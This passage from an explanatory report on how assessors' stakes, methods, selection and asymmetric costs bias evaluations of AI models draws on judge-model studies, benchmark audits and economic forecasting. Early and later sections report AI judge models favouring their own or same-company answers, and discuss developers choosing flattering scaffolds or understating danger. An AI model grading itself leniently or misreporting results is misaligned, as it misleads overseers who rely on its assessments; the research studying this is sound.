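Many groups now use language models to grade other models' answers. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) removed the second half of the user's last message from 50 medical conversations and checked whether four models recognised that they lacked information. Model judges from four companies approved 66–84% of a sample of 50 responses, while one independent clinician approved 52% and another 70%. All four judges overstated safety compared with the stricter clinician, but the clinicians differed so much that the size of the error is uncertain.

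The judges also tended to favour models from their own companies. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the advantage was about 10 percentage points after Afrasyab adjusted for each judge's general leniency, enough to change which model looked most cautious. A developer that uses one of its models to grade another could therefore get a flattering result without intending to, and an outside tester who used the same judge would get it too.

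*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) shows that when one judge grades every answer, adding questions doesn't average out the judge's tendency to favour particular systems. Asking the judge to choose the better of two answers largely removed this problem, but a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Testers can correct for that by showing each pair in both orders.

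Using judges from several developers may help a little. *SynthAVE* (2026) used AI judges to check labels for products sold online, and found that 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a family of models and 0.34 between families, so adding a judge from a new family helped more than adding another prompt. Kohli found a much smaller difference, about 0.44 against 0.39, and the most closely correlated pair in that panel was a model from Anthropic and one from Google.

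### How culture acts

Human assessors can also make correlated errors. *Groupthink*, a term popularised by the psychologist Irving Janis in the 1970s, is the tendency of a close-knit group to value agreement over realistically assessing the alternatives. The International Monetary Fund's evaluators listed it among the reasons the Fund failed to warn of the 2008 financial crisis. A shared culture can produce shared errors even among people who never meet, because people with the same training learn the same tools and the same sense of what needs checking. This may be one reason why three reviewers per problem missed so many faults in SWE-bench Verified, although the later auditors had the advantage of knowing which problems a strong model kept failing.

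When assessors defer to a consensus, the group looks more certain but becomes less reliable. If five assessors are each right 70% of the time and work independently, their majority verdict will be right 84% of the time. If one publishes first and the other four defer to that verdict, all five will always agree, but they will be right only 70% of the time.

An error can survive when everyone assumes that somebody else has checked, as a small incident involving FrontierMath suggests. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* says that the first public sample problem contained a nonsensical formula, which apparently nobody had reported until one reader did. The problem's author confirmed the mistake. In its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI asked engineers to judge each task before they used the automated analysis, so that they would not simply defer to it. The engineers marked 249 tasks as broken,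 while the automated review marked 200.

Dissent is also riskier than agreement. Assessors whose figures match everyone else's seldom have to defend them, while a dissenter has to explain the difference and may look incompetent if the consensus proves right. Someone who privately puts a risk at 30% may therefore report 15% when colleagues have all reported 10%. The published estimates will then be closer together than the private ones, and readers may mistake the narrow range for precision. Incentives don't always favour conformity, though. The research institutes in Ashiya's study of Japanese forecasters seem to have made extreme predictions to attract attention.

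Assessors can also inherit a threat model, an account of who might cause harm and how. A few early papers describe the danger, other researchers build tests around that description, and later assessors reuse the tests because they are well known. Wohnig and colleagues observe that benchmarks often gain legitimacy through peer review or citations instead of careful design, and that researchers give little status to making new datasets.

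Tests for biological risk show how this can happen. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, examined eight developers and found that three public benchmarks recurred most often. Of these, only the Virology Capabilities Test aimed at practical knowledge relevant to making viruses. LAB-Bench was designed to test whether AI could assist biologists, and WMDP was designed to help researchers make models forget hazardous information.

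None of the three directly tests hands-on skill or access to laboratories, which sceptics consider the main obstacles to making a weapon. If the sceptics are right, all developers who infer danger from high scores are overstating it. Ho and Berg doubted that hands-on skill mattered as much as some sceptics claimed, and thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding precautions while the question remained open.

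### Whether a shared method persists because it suits the people paying

A critic could argue that faulty shared methods last because they suit whoever pays for the testing. Drug companies, for example, helped spread a measure that made heart drugs look good. Ho and Berg note that AI developers have an incentive to test too little for biological risk, because an alarming result would require them to take further safety measures.

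If the reply is right, the faults that persist should mostly favour the funders. FrontierMath doesn't fit that prediction well. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it, but the benchmark's errors lowered scores, and a company advertising its models would want higher ones.

How quickly payers correct faults would be better evidence, because they could be quick to fix the faults that hurt them and slow to fix the ones that help. OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified after the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so the test had begun to make progress look slow. But it also withdrew its support for SWE-Bench Pro, where scores had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Two decisions by one company can't show whether payers correct faults selectively. A researcher would need a long list of known faults that records whether each one helped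 or hurt the payer, when the payer learned of it, and how long the correction took.

If people with no stake in the results also use a method, a critic can't rely on its convenience for developers as evidence of incentive-driven bias. AISI's low token limit, for example, probably reflected cost or habit. But use by neutral people doesn't rule out the payers' influence either, as the spread of the heart-drug measure showed. To show that incentives explain a method's use, investigators would have to show that payers renewed funding or access for people who used it and withdrew them from people who changed to a stricter one, as drug companies did when they cancelled Winkle's contracts.

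Developers' reliance on question-and-answer tests for biological risk is hard to interpret, because laboratory trials are expensive and we would expect the same reliance under either explanation. The critic's case would be stronger if developers kept refusing a better test that cost no more than the ones they already ran. By the time Ho and Berg wrote, at least one developer, Anthropic, had paid for stronger evidence by funding longer studies of how laboratory skill affects the risk.

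## Comparisons that can separate stake from method

We can write any assessor's claim about an AI model as the sum of four parts:

claim = truth + method effect + (sensitivity × stake) + chance

The *method effect* is the error that anyone using the same method would make. *Sensitivity* is how much the claim changes for each unit of the assessor's stake. An assessor with a large stake and a sensitivity of zero has a motive to mislead but doesn't act on it.

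Suppose a developer's scores for ten models are 9 points too high on average. If we count the developer's stake as 1, the method effect and the sensitivity to stake must add up to about 9. They could be 9 and 0, 0 and 9, or even 14 and −5, if a very generous test outweighs the developer's caution. Scores for ten more models would reduce the part due to chance but leave all these possibilities open. Separating the two causes requires cases in which the stake changes while the method stays the same, or the reverse. Selection effects and uneven consequences of error would add further terms to the equation.

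### A two-by-two example

Suppose a developer and an outside tester both run the same model on the same benchmark, and each uses two scaffolds:

| | Developer's scaffold | Standard scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Developer runs the test | 70 | 64 |
| Outsider runs the test | 68 | 61 |

The developer publishes 70 and the outsider publishes 61, which leaves a gap of 9 points to explain.

If the outsider switches to the developer's scaffold first, the score rises 7 points, from 61 to 68, and the other 2 points of the gap depend on who runs the test. If the developer replaces the outsider first, the score rises 3 points, from 61 to 64, and the scaffold accounts for the other 6. Neither split is more correct than the other. They differ because the scaffold adds one point more when the outsider uses it than when the developer does, and the table gives no basis for attributing that point to either cause.

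Reading down a column compares people with different stakes who use the same method. This assumes that they use it in the same way. The developer's staff may know their scaffold better, allow the model more tokens or rerun tasks that crashed, and any of these could produce a gap of 2 or 3 points even if nobody's stake influenced the result. Chance could also produce that gap, because two runs of a 500-question test can differ by that much under identical conditions. Both parties should therefore repeat their runs before anyone interprets the gap.

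The assessments in each row use different methods, but the stake is the same. For example, AISI's estimates rose when it raised the token limit for its cybersecurity tests. Its stake had not changed, so the rise came from the change in method. This comparison fails if assessors try several methods and disclose only some of them. It also can't show which method is more accurate.

We should expect differences in the scaffold to explain much of the gap in many real cases. *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026), which tests AI agents on scientific work, cites evidence that changing the scaffold can affect results about as much as changing the model.

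### When the motive works through the method

The developer chose the scaffold, so the 6 or 7 points due to it may not be purely a method effect. If the developer's staff tried several scaffolds and published the most flattering result, its stake may have produced the whole 9-point gap. An analyst who subtracts the scaffold's contribution before looking for the effect of that stake will attribute at most 2 or 3 points to it.

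In a disputed study, *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 158 researchers in 71 teams used the same survey data to study whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. The researchers had first stated whether they thought immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. They had little to gain from either answer, so the study concerns the influence of their opinions rather than money.

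The teams produced 1,253 estimates. After adjusting for factors such as academic discipline and experience, Borjas and Breznau found that teams in favour of immigration estimated more positive effects on public support than teams opposed to it. The gap was as large as the distance between the 16th and 63rd percentiles of the adjusted estimates. Five choices of method accounted for about two-thirds of the gap, including which countries to cover and whether to measure immigration by the share of residents born abroad or by yearly net arrivals.

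An earlier analysis of the same experiment, also co-authored by Breznau, found that the researchers' characteristics did not explain their results. That analysis adjusted for the teams' choices of method. Borjas and Breznau argue that this adjustment hid the effect of the researchers' opinions, because those opinions affected the results through the methods the teams chose.

It is now unclear whether there was any effect to conceal. *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding* (Auspurg and Brüderl, 2026) says that the result depends on a coding error that effectively excluded 80 data points from four teams, all of which contradicted it. When Auspurg and Brüderl corrected the error, the effect was no longer statistically significant. According to the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, they ran 84 versions of the analysis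 and found a significant effect only in the original version and two close variants. In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) deny that there was a coding error and stand by their conclusions.

The study is also weak evidence that opinions biased the results, because only nine teams opposed immigration and the gap in average estimates was small until Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the researchers' disciplines. But the argument against adjusting for method is logical and doesn't depend on who is right about the data.

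One remedy is to have people judge the methods without seeing the results. Other participants in the same experiment did this, and on average they gave lower marks to teams with strong views on either side than to moderate teams. Because they hadn't seen the results, their low marks can't be a reaction to an unwelcome answer. Low marks still don't prove that a method is wrong, since reviewers may prefer conventional methods.

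An AI developer that chooses the scaffold with the highest score may simply be doing good elicitation. Comparing the developer's advertised scores with its tests for danger reveals more. If staff use an elaborate scaffold to measure coding ability but plain questions to measure dangerous biological ability, ignorance of better methods can't explain the difference. They may still have an innocent reason, such as cost or a scaffold that doesn't suit the biological tasks.

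### Error against the size of the stake

If a stake causes an error, a larger stake should usually cause a larger error. Suppose a developer's stake is 1 for a minor update and 3 for a flagship model, and its scores are 5 points too high for the update and 9 for the flagship. The error grows by 4 points as the stake grows by 2, so the sensitivity is 2 points per unit of stake. The remaining 3 points of each error are the method effect. This calculation assumes that the developer tested both models equally well. If the flagship got a more generous test that added 4 points, the same errors could arise even if the stake had no effect. Economists have made this kind of comparison with the International Monetary Fund's forecasts for countries that borrow from it.

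The stock analysts who forecast companies' earnings offer a richer test, because their stakes vary in several ways. Chen and Jiang (2005), in *Analysts’ Weighting of Private and Public Information*, studied about 1.37 million forecasts by 5,306 analysts. They treated each forecast as a mixture of the analyst's private estimate and the consensus of earlier forecasts:

forecast = k × private estimate + (1 − k) × consensus

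The best value of k, called h, depends on how reliable the private estimate is. If an analyst uses a larger weight, a predictable share of the forecast's distance from the consensus, equal to 1 − h/k, will be error. Suppose the consensus is $1.00 a share, the private estimate is $1.40 and the two are equally reliable. Then h is 0.5 and the best forecast is $1.20. An analyst who uses a weight of 0.75 will forecast $1.30, and on average 10 cents of the 30-cent distance will be error. Because this error is predictable, a researcher can detect the wrong weight without seeing the private estimate.

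Chen and Jiang found that analysts exaggerated good news and played down bad news. Each dollar by which an analyst's forecast exceeded the consensus came with about 75 cents of overestimate, and each dollar below the consensus still came with about 14 cents of overestimate.

Analysts might do this because they sincerely overrate the companies they choose to follow, or because they want to please those companies' managers. If they were sincere, their optimism should not depend on what they stood to gain or lose from it. But they were more optimistic when their employers went on to do underwriting business with the company. Their forecasts were less distorted early in their careers and shortly before the results came out, when a mistake would probably do more harm to their reputations.

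Chen and Jiang also tested whether overconfidence explained why analysts gave too much weight to private information. Overconfident analysts should exaggerate more after a run of success, and the analysts did, but those seeking commissions or a reputation should too. The two explanations lead to different predictions about trading volume and skill. Analysts exaggerated more when they covered heavily traded shares, where a striking forecast can bring their firms more commission. Among analysts with similar records, the less skilled exaggerated more, which suggests that they knew their limits and were trying to stand out.

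Chen and Jiang concluded that incentives played a larger part than cognitive bias, though they allowed that some analysts probably had cognitive biases. Their measures of stake are indirect. For example, a company may give its underwriting business to a bank because the bank's analyst was already optimistic about the company. That wouldn't explain the results on trading volume or timing, so the comparisons together make a stronger case for incentives than any one of them does alone.

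### Before and after a change in independence

Sometimes an assessment passes to someone with a different stake in the result. Chile, for example, gave panels of independent experts control of key assumptions in its budget. If errors shrink after a change like this, the old assessor's stake may have caused them, but methods may also have improved everywhere in the meantime.

*Difference-in-differences* is a way to remove such a general trend by subtracting the change in a comparison group. Suppose developer A hands its safety tests to an outside firm, and its average understatement of danger falls from 12 points to 5. Over the same period developer B, which still runs its own tests, improves from 11 points to 8. The estimated effect of the transfer is the difference between the two improvements:

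(12 − 5) − (11 − 8) = 4 points

This assumes that without the transfer A would have improved by 3 points, as B did. That may be wrong, because organisations often accept reform after an unusually bad error, and such errors tend to be followed by smaller ones whether or not anything changes. The outside firm may also bring new tests as well as independence, which an investigator could check for by asking it to run A's old tests too.

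### AI judges that grade themselves

The same double subtraction can reveal favouritism without any change over time. Brueckner and colleagues gave nine AI models 178 requests that scientists and other users had sent to a commercial research tool. Three AI judges then graded all the work out of 10. Two of the judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, were also among the nine contestants, so they graded their own work, although Brueckner and colleagues had removed the models' names. They measured each judge's self-preference as follows:

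self-preference = (judge's score for itself − judge's average score for the others) − (other judges' score for it − other judges' average score for the others)

The first bracket measures how much better the judge rates itself than its rivals. Some of that difference may be deserved, so the second bracket subtracts the lead that the other judges give it. Any general strictness or leniency in a judge's scoring also cancels out.

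GPT-5.6 Sol gave itself 7.90 and the other eight models an average of about 5.05, a lead of 2.85. The other two judges gave it about 8.11 and the rest about 6.09, a lead of 2.02. Its self-preference was therefore +0.83, about twice the margin by which it finished first. Grok 4.5's was only +0.11. GPT-5.6 Sol was the strictest of the three judges, but it was less strict with itself than with the other models. Comparing its score for itself directly with the other judges' scores for it would have missed this effect, because its own score was slightly lower.

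The formula assumes that a judge is equally strict with all the other contestants. A judge that is harsh on poor work but fair to good work would seem to favour itself if it were one of the best models. That probably isn't the whole explanation here, because GPT-5.6 Sol gave only 6.40 to Claude Opus 5, which the other two judges ranked first with scores of 8.15 and 8.29. Sol also ranked GPT-5.6 Luna, from the same company, second, while both other judges ranked Luna fourth. Brueckner and colleagues could not tell whether Sol was responding to Luna's similarity to itself or really disagreed with the other judges about quality.

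The judge model had no stake in the result. A model may favour its own answers because the same tendencies affect how it writes and how it judges. Human assessors could do the same, so a developer's leniency towards its own model does not by itself prove a commercial motive. It would be useful to know whether the leniency increases when more money is at stake.

### Public forecasts and private ones

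People who adjust their public claims to impress an audience have less reason to adjust their private ones. Ideally, researchers would compare what the same person says publicly and privately at the same time, but they rarely have both.

Gemmi and Valchev (2023), in *Biased Surveys*, compared two groups instead. The first was the roughly 40 forecasters who answer the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey of expectations for the US economy. Many of them compete for attention, and a forecaster who wants to stand out has a reason to underuse information that everyone has. Gemmi and Valchev tested this with the previous survey's average forecast, which all participants could see.

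The forecasters did give too little weight to the earlier average forecast. When that average for economic growth was one percentage point above a forecaster's own earlier forecast, growth tended to come in 0.57 points above the forecaster's new forecast, after allowing for the size of the revision. Gemmi and Valchev found the same neglect for all 15 economic series they examined, although for most series forecasters overreacted to their other information. A general tendency to overreact to news doesn't explain this pattern, because it should affect public and private news alike.

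The second group was the staff of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, who prepare forecasts for its decisions. The bank publishes these only after five years, so the staff have little reason to stand out. Their forecasts mostly lacked both biases, with exceptions for government spending and, on one measure, consumer prices. This supports the incentive explanation, but the two groups differ in more than their audience. The Federal Reserve's economists have their own models and resources, and may be better at using public information. The estimates of their biases are also less precise, because they produce one forecast where the survey has dozens.

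The survey is anonymous, but its answers could still reflect a wish to impress people, because a forecast written for clients keeps its bias when its author copies it into an anonymous form. When the European Central Bank asked participants in a similar anonymous survey how they prepared their answers, more than 80% in 2013 said they submitted their latest available forecast instead of making a new one. An anonymous poll of AI developers' employees could have the same defect if they repeated the company's published position. Finding the same bias in named and anonymous answers would therefore not rule out incentives as the cause.

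Broer and Kohlhas, in *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, studied the same American survey and reached the opposite conclusion. They found that forecasters sometimes overreact to public information and sometimes underreact, a pattern they say the leading theories of strategic forecasting can't explain. They favour overconfidence as the explanation, because forecasters who underestimate how much others know will misread public figures that reflect other people's knowledge, and can err in either direction. They also found direct signs of overconfidence in the probabilities forecasters attached to different outcomes.

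Gemmi and Valchev reply that Broer and Kohlhas should have measured how far the earlier average differed from each forecaster's previous figure, rather than using the average by itself. With that change, the mixed results become consistent underreaction. The correction seems reasonable, but it doesn't rule out overconfidence, since forecasters who overrate their private information would also neglect public information. The comparison with the Federal Reserve is better evidence for incentives, despite its flaws.

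As with the publicity hypothesis that Ashiya tested, the stake here would scatter forecasts more than bias them. Many of the exaggerations cancel out, and Gemmi and Valchev calculate that the average forecast is more accurate than it would be if everyone reported their true beliefs.

### Uneven scrutiny in the records

If a company's records show that its staff checked alarming results harder than reassuring ones, the staff may have done so to protect the company or because the alarming results surprised them.

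*There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases* (Ferman and Finamor, 2025) measured this in a programming exercise for applicants to research jobs at the World Bank. The applicants had to estimate the effect of a teaching programme on test scores, just after reading about six similar programmes that worked. The true effect was about zero, but the data used 99 to mark missing scores, and anyone who treated 99 as a real score got a false result. Ferman and Finamor randomly assigned whether this mistake would at first make the programme look helpful, as the applicants expected, or harmful.

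Among applicants who had shown they could do the basic analysis, only 7.8% noticed the mistake when it gave the expected answer. An unexpected answer raised this by about 1.4 percentage points, a relative increase of almost 20%. The evidence is borderline. If surprise had no effect, there would be about a 5% probability of a difference at least this large in either direction. The applicants wanted a job and had no reason to prefer one finding about the programme over another, so even clearly uneven checking would not prove a motive.

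To separate motive from surprise, an investigator needs to know what staff expected before each test. Suppose staff rerun 60% of surprising unwelcome results but only 20% of equally surprising welcome ones. Surprise can't explain that difference, but it could come from a stake in the result or from a belief that a false alarm does more harm than a false reassurance. The comparison also depends on complete records of predictions and reruns, which people with something to hide may not keep.

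### Statements against interest

A claim that harms the person making it is usually more believable than one that helps them. Suppose a developer that wants to release its models reports danger in 60% of the dangerous ones and 2% of the safe ones, and calls the rest safe. A reader who initially thinks a new model is 50% likely to be dangerous should raise that to 97% if the developer reports danger. If the developer reports that the model is safe, the reader's confidence in its safety should rise only to 71%.

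This reasoning depends on knowing which answer serves the developer. If alarming reports attract customers, the developer might report danger in 80% of its dangerous models and 30% of its safe ones. A report of danger should then raise the reader's belief that the model is dangerous to only 73%. Small admissions can also be an easy way to gain trust for larger claims, and developers make some admissions only because an outsider is about to publish the same finding.

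OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro while models' scores on the benchmark were rising quickly. The decision seems to go against the company's interest, which is evidence that its stake did not decide that judgement. However, OpenAI may have had another interest, such as a reputation for careful measurement. An admission about a coding benchmark is also weak evidence of how the company would treat an unwelcome result in a test that could delay a release.

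## One-sided errors that need neither a motive nor a bad method

Honest assessors who use sound methods can still err mostly in one direction. They may deliberately lean towards the less harmful mistake, or people may act only on the estimates that happened to come out best. Anyone accusing an assessor of bias should first rule out both explanations.

### Leaning towards the cheaper mistake

Suppose a tester must report a single figure for how often a model gives dangerous help. Each point by which the figure falls short of the truth does nine times as much harm as a point of exaggeration. The tester's central estimate is 10%, but the truth could be a few points higher or lower. Raising the figure slightly does nine units of good if the truth is higher and one unit of harm if it is lower, so the tester should keep raising it until:

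9 × (chance that the truth is higher) = 1 × (chance that the truth is lower)

The two chances add up to 100%, so the chance that the truth is higher is 10%. The best figure to report is therefore the 90th percentile of the tester's belief. If that belief is a bell curve centred on 10% with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the tester should report 13.8%. If underestimating were only three times as bad as overestimating, the best figure would be the 75th percentile, and if the two errors were equally bad, it would be the median.

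If the tester's beliefs are well calibrated, meaning that things given a 90% chance happen 90% of the time, the reports will exceed the true value nine times in ten, and their average error will be +3.8 points. An outsider seeing only this record might call the tester an alarmist, but reporting any other figure would do more harm on average. A developer can apply the same reasoning by switching on safeguards before it knows that a model needs them.

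A cautious estimate can mislead readers who don't know it is cautious. An official who mistakes the cautious figure of 13.8% for a central estimate and adds the same margin again will arrive at 17.7%. That figure would exceed the truth more than 99% of the time, which is justified only if a miss is about 190 times as bad as a false alarm. The tester can prevent this mistake by reporting the central estimate and the cautious figure separately.

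### Recovering the costs from past errors

When economists find that forecasts are biased, they often conclude that the forecasters used information badly. Elliott, Timmermann and Komunjer (2005), in *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss*, devised a test that works backwards from a forecaster's errors to the costs that would make those errors sensible. In one version, the cost grows with the square of the error:

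cost = a × error² if the claim is too low

cost = (1 − a) × error² if the claim is too high

If a is 0.5, the two mistakes are equally costly. If it is 0.9, a claim that is too low costs nine times as much as one that is too high by the same amount. A forecaster who minimises the average cost will make claims for which, in the long run:

a = total overstatement / (total overstatement + total understatement)

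Suppose a tester's last five errors were +5, +3, −2, +6 and +4 points. The overstatements add up to 18 and the understatement is 2, so *a* is 18/20, or 0.9. In the earlier example, where harm grew in proportion to the error, *a* would be the share of claims that turned out too high.

Some value of a will fit almost any one-sided record, so finding one proves little. The test is whether the same value still fits when the errors are grouped by something the forecaster already knew. Suppose the implied loss ratio is 20 to 1 in assessments that follow a large overstatement and 4 to 1 in the rest. The previous error shouldn't affect the loss from the next one, so no single ratio explains both groups, and the forecaster has probably failed to learn from past mistakes.

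Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005), in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, applied the test to 108 participants in the American survey that Gemmi and Valchev also studied. Ninety of them underestimated growth in US output on average. A standard test, which assumes that overestimates and underestimates are equally bad for the forecaster, rejected unbiased forecasting for 29 of the 108, where chance alone would produce about five rejections. When Elliott and colleagues allowed one kind of error to be worse than the other, most versions of their test rejected no more forecasters than chance would. The difference required was modest. For most forecasters, an overestimate had to be between one and about 2.3 times as bad as an underestimate.

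These results don't prove that the forecasters used information well. Some supplied only 20 forecasts, and Elliott and colleagues warn that the test often misses real faults in samples that small.

The test also can't show who bears the losses. A tester may lean towards alarm because an attack would hurt the public, or because missing a danger would end the tester's career. Either reason could make a missed danger count nine times as much as a false alarm, and the errors would be the same. A developer might lose nine times as much from a false alarm, which delays a release, as from a missed danger, whose victims are mostly other people. It would then report the 10th percentile of its belief and pass the test as rational, even though incentives caused the bias. Elliott and colleagues mention pay that depends on impressing clients as a possible source of uneven losses.

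They also looked at a second survey, which recorded where forecasters worked. The academics came closer to treating the two mistakes equally than those in industry or banking. The test rejected the combination of equal costs and rational forecasting for none of the six academics, one of the 12 industry forecasters and six of the 15 bankers. Employers' costs could explain this difference, but the groups are tiny.

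Wang and Lee (2014), in *Asymmetric loss in the Greenbook and the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, applied the method to successive periods and found that the implied asymmetry changed in both size and direction. The relative harm of erring in each direction may really change, for example when fear of inflation gives way to fear of recession. But a claim about relative harm, like a claim about motive, is informative only if someone makes it in advance.

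Few AI assessments are ready for this test. Statisticians publish economic growth figures within months, but people may never learn how often a model actually gives dangerous help.

### Acting on the best of several estimates

Suppose a company trains ten variants of a model, each with a true score of 70 on some benchmark. Each measured score has a standard error of 2 points, which is the typical distance between it and the true score. The company releases the variant with the highest measured score and publishes that score. The highest of ten independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the published score will average about 73.1, or about 3 points too high, even though every test was fair.

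| Equally good variants tested | Average overstatement of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 5.0 |

If the company gave equal weight to a high coding score and a low danger score when it chose a variant, it would overstate coding ability by about 2.2 points on average and understate danger by the same amount. A commercial stake should produce the same pattern, so the pattern alone does not prove that a stake influenced the tests.

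*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, traces the name for this effect to a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler. People who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if each estimate is unbiased. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (2007) replaced some faulty simulation results but kept the finding that the disappointment is smaller when the options' true values are further apart. If the true scores of the ten variants had a standard deviation of 2 points, the average overstatement would be 2.2 points instead of 3.1. With a standard deviation of 6 points, it would be 1.0, because a variant that is really better needs less luck to get the top score.

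The 2006 paper and a similar one by the blogger both propose a correction that moves each score towards the group's average:

adjusted score = average + (score − average) × s² / (s² + e²)

Here, s is the standard deviation of the true scores and e is the standard error of each test. If both are 2 points, a variant that scored 74 in a group averaging 70 gets an adjusted score of 72. If the variants are equally good, s is zero and every adjusted score is 70. Readers need the losing scores to make this correction, so they can't make it when a developer privately tests many variants before entering a leaderboard.

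A simpler remedy is to retest the winning variant on new questions and publish only the second score. Reusing the old questions would again favor a variant that happened to suit them. If the same staff get a score 3 points lower with the same scaffold, selection explains the drop better than their stake in the result, which hasn't changed.

### The dispute over construction costs

Researchers have argued for years about whether selection or dishonesty explains why large construction projects cost more than estimated. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared the final costs of 258 transport projects with the estimates available when the decision to build was made. Costs exceeded the estimate in 86% of cases. The average overrun was 28%, ranging from 20% for roads to 45% for railways, and overruns had not shrunk in 70 years.

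Flyvbjerg and colleagues reasoned that honest technical mistakes should fall on both sides of the truth and shrink as methods improve. Optimism would explain the direction of the errors, but they doubted that a whole profession could stay optimistic for 70 years without learning from experience. Promoters win approval with low estimates and seldom face consequences for being wrong. Flyvbjerg and colleagues therefore judged lying to be the best explanation, but conceded that they had not conclusively proved this.

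Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe interviews by Martin Wachs in which American planners, engineers and economists said they had "cooked" forecasts to satisfy superiors. *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) quotes a British planner as saying, "You will often as a planner know the real costs." These interviews are good evidence that deception occurs, but there are too few of them to show how much of the average overrun it causes.

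*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) gave honest optimism a larger role. It cites an experiment in which students took 55 days on average to finish a thesis, 22 more than they had predicted. The students had no funding to win, so people can evidently underestimate how long their own work will take without that incentive. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) explains that Flyvbjerg still expected political motives to dominate in the largest projects.

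Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, rejected the claim that overruns on finished projects would centre on zero if errors were honest. Suppose four proposed bridges would each cost 100 million, and engineers estimate 80, 90, 110 and 120 million. The estimates are right on average. If the government builds the two that look cheapest, it will expect to pay 170 million but pay 200 million, an overrun of 18%.

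They tested whether this effect could be large enough by simulating a choice among 461 real proposals for Swedish roads and railways. They treated the official costs and benefits as true, added random errors that were right on average, and picked the 100 proposals with the best apparent ratio of benefits to costs. Errors with a standard deviation of 30% produced average cost overruns of about 15%, and a standard deviation of 50% produced about 30%. Average overruns in 21 earlier studies ranged from zero to 50%.

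Selection could also explain why the overruns lasted so long. If estimates for all the candidates are right on average, the estimators have no general error to correct. Eliasson and Fosgerau proved that a government which responds to overruns by requiring higher estimated returns will make the bias worse, because the choice of projects will then depend more on luck. The government should still use the estimates, because the projects it chooses with them will be better on average than projects picked at random.

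The simulation shows that selection could produce overruns of the observed size, but Eliasson and Fosgerau had to assume how large the estimating errors were. They say they refuted Flyvbjerg's argument, not his conclusion. In *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, a study of 2,062 public investments, Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021) concede that selection could make honest estimates look biased, but they still attribute the overruns mainly to human behaviour.

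Comparing roads with railways doesn't show whether incentives or selection explain the errors. Road costs overran less, and Flyvbjerg (2013), in *Survival of the Un-fittest*, reports that road traffic was on average 9.5% above forecast, while railways carried about half the passengers expected. Flyvbjerg and colleagues had speculated that road builders have less reason to understate costs, since a formula distributes most American highway money. But projects that don't compete for money also go through less selection, so both explanations predict smaller errors.

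Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, used newer Swedish records to study when costs rise. On average, a project's estimated cost grew by almost 60% between when it first entered the national plan and when it was ready to start. Among 276 projects finished between 2004 and 2022, final costs were only 4% above the estimate at the go-ahead. The government rarely cancelled a project once it was in the plan, so it effectively chose which projects to build based on the early estimates.

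Those early figures tended to match the most common outcome, while a minority of very expensive projects raised the average. Honest estimates of the most likely cost will therefore be too low on average, even without selection. Eliasson sees little reason for the Swedish Transport Administration to understate costs, because its budget doesn't depend on individual projects, but thinks outside beneficiaries might understate them. Eliasson works for the agency, so readers may want to give that judgement a little less weight.

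### Data that would decide it

The final costs of rejected projects would be the most useful evidence, but they don't exist. A government could approximate them by having independent engineers estimate the cost of every candidate before it chooses. Suppose promoters' figures are 10% below the engineers' across 100 candidates, but 25% below them for the 20 that the government builds. About 10 points of the 25-point gap existed before the choice, and selection added the other 15. If the two sets of figures agreed on average across all 100, the promoters could hardly be understating costs more than the engineers.

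The engineers might share the promoters' optimism. Comparing their estimates with the final costs of the 20 finished projects would help show whether they do, provided that the engineers worked from separate data and their estimates played no part in choosing the projects. Telling optimism from deception would then require the promoters' private estimates, or cases where the reward for a low figure changed but the estimating method didn't.

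Eliasson and Fosgerau suggest a test that needs data only from finished projects. If selection causes the bias, and estimating errors simply add to or subtract from the true payoff, the overstatement should be smaller for projects with higher actual payoffs, because a poor project needs a larger overestimate to be selected. But promoters of poor projects also have more reason to lie, so deception could produce the same pattern.

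AI developers could supply better evidence than builders can. Nobody can measure the final cost of a rejected bridge because it was never built, but an AI company can keep its rejected model variants and let an outsider test all ten.

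## Government budget forecasts: where the stake shows

Every year governments forecast their budget balance, which is revenue minus spending. An optimistic forecast lets ministers cut taxes or raise spending without appearing to run up debt. The actual balance is known within a year or two, so economists can measure the errors. They can also compare governments that gain a lot from an optimistic forecast with governments that gain less.

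### The average error

Frankel (2011), in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, collected official forecasts from 33 countries, 26 of them European. The forecasts were too optimistic on average, and more so for years further ahead. The budget errors below are percentages of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces in a year.

| Years ahead | Budget balance overstated by | Annual growth overstated by |
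|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% of GDP | 0.4 points |
| 2 | 0.8% | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 1.5% | 1.8 points |

American and British budget forecasts for three years ahead were too optimistic by about 3% of GDP. That is roughly the size of those countries' actual deficits, so in effect both governments kept predicting that the deficit would disappear. Forecasts in Canada, New Zealand and South Africa were too pessimistic on average.

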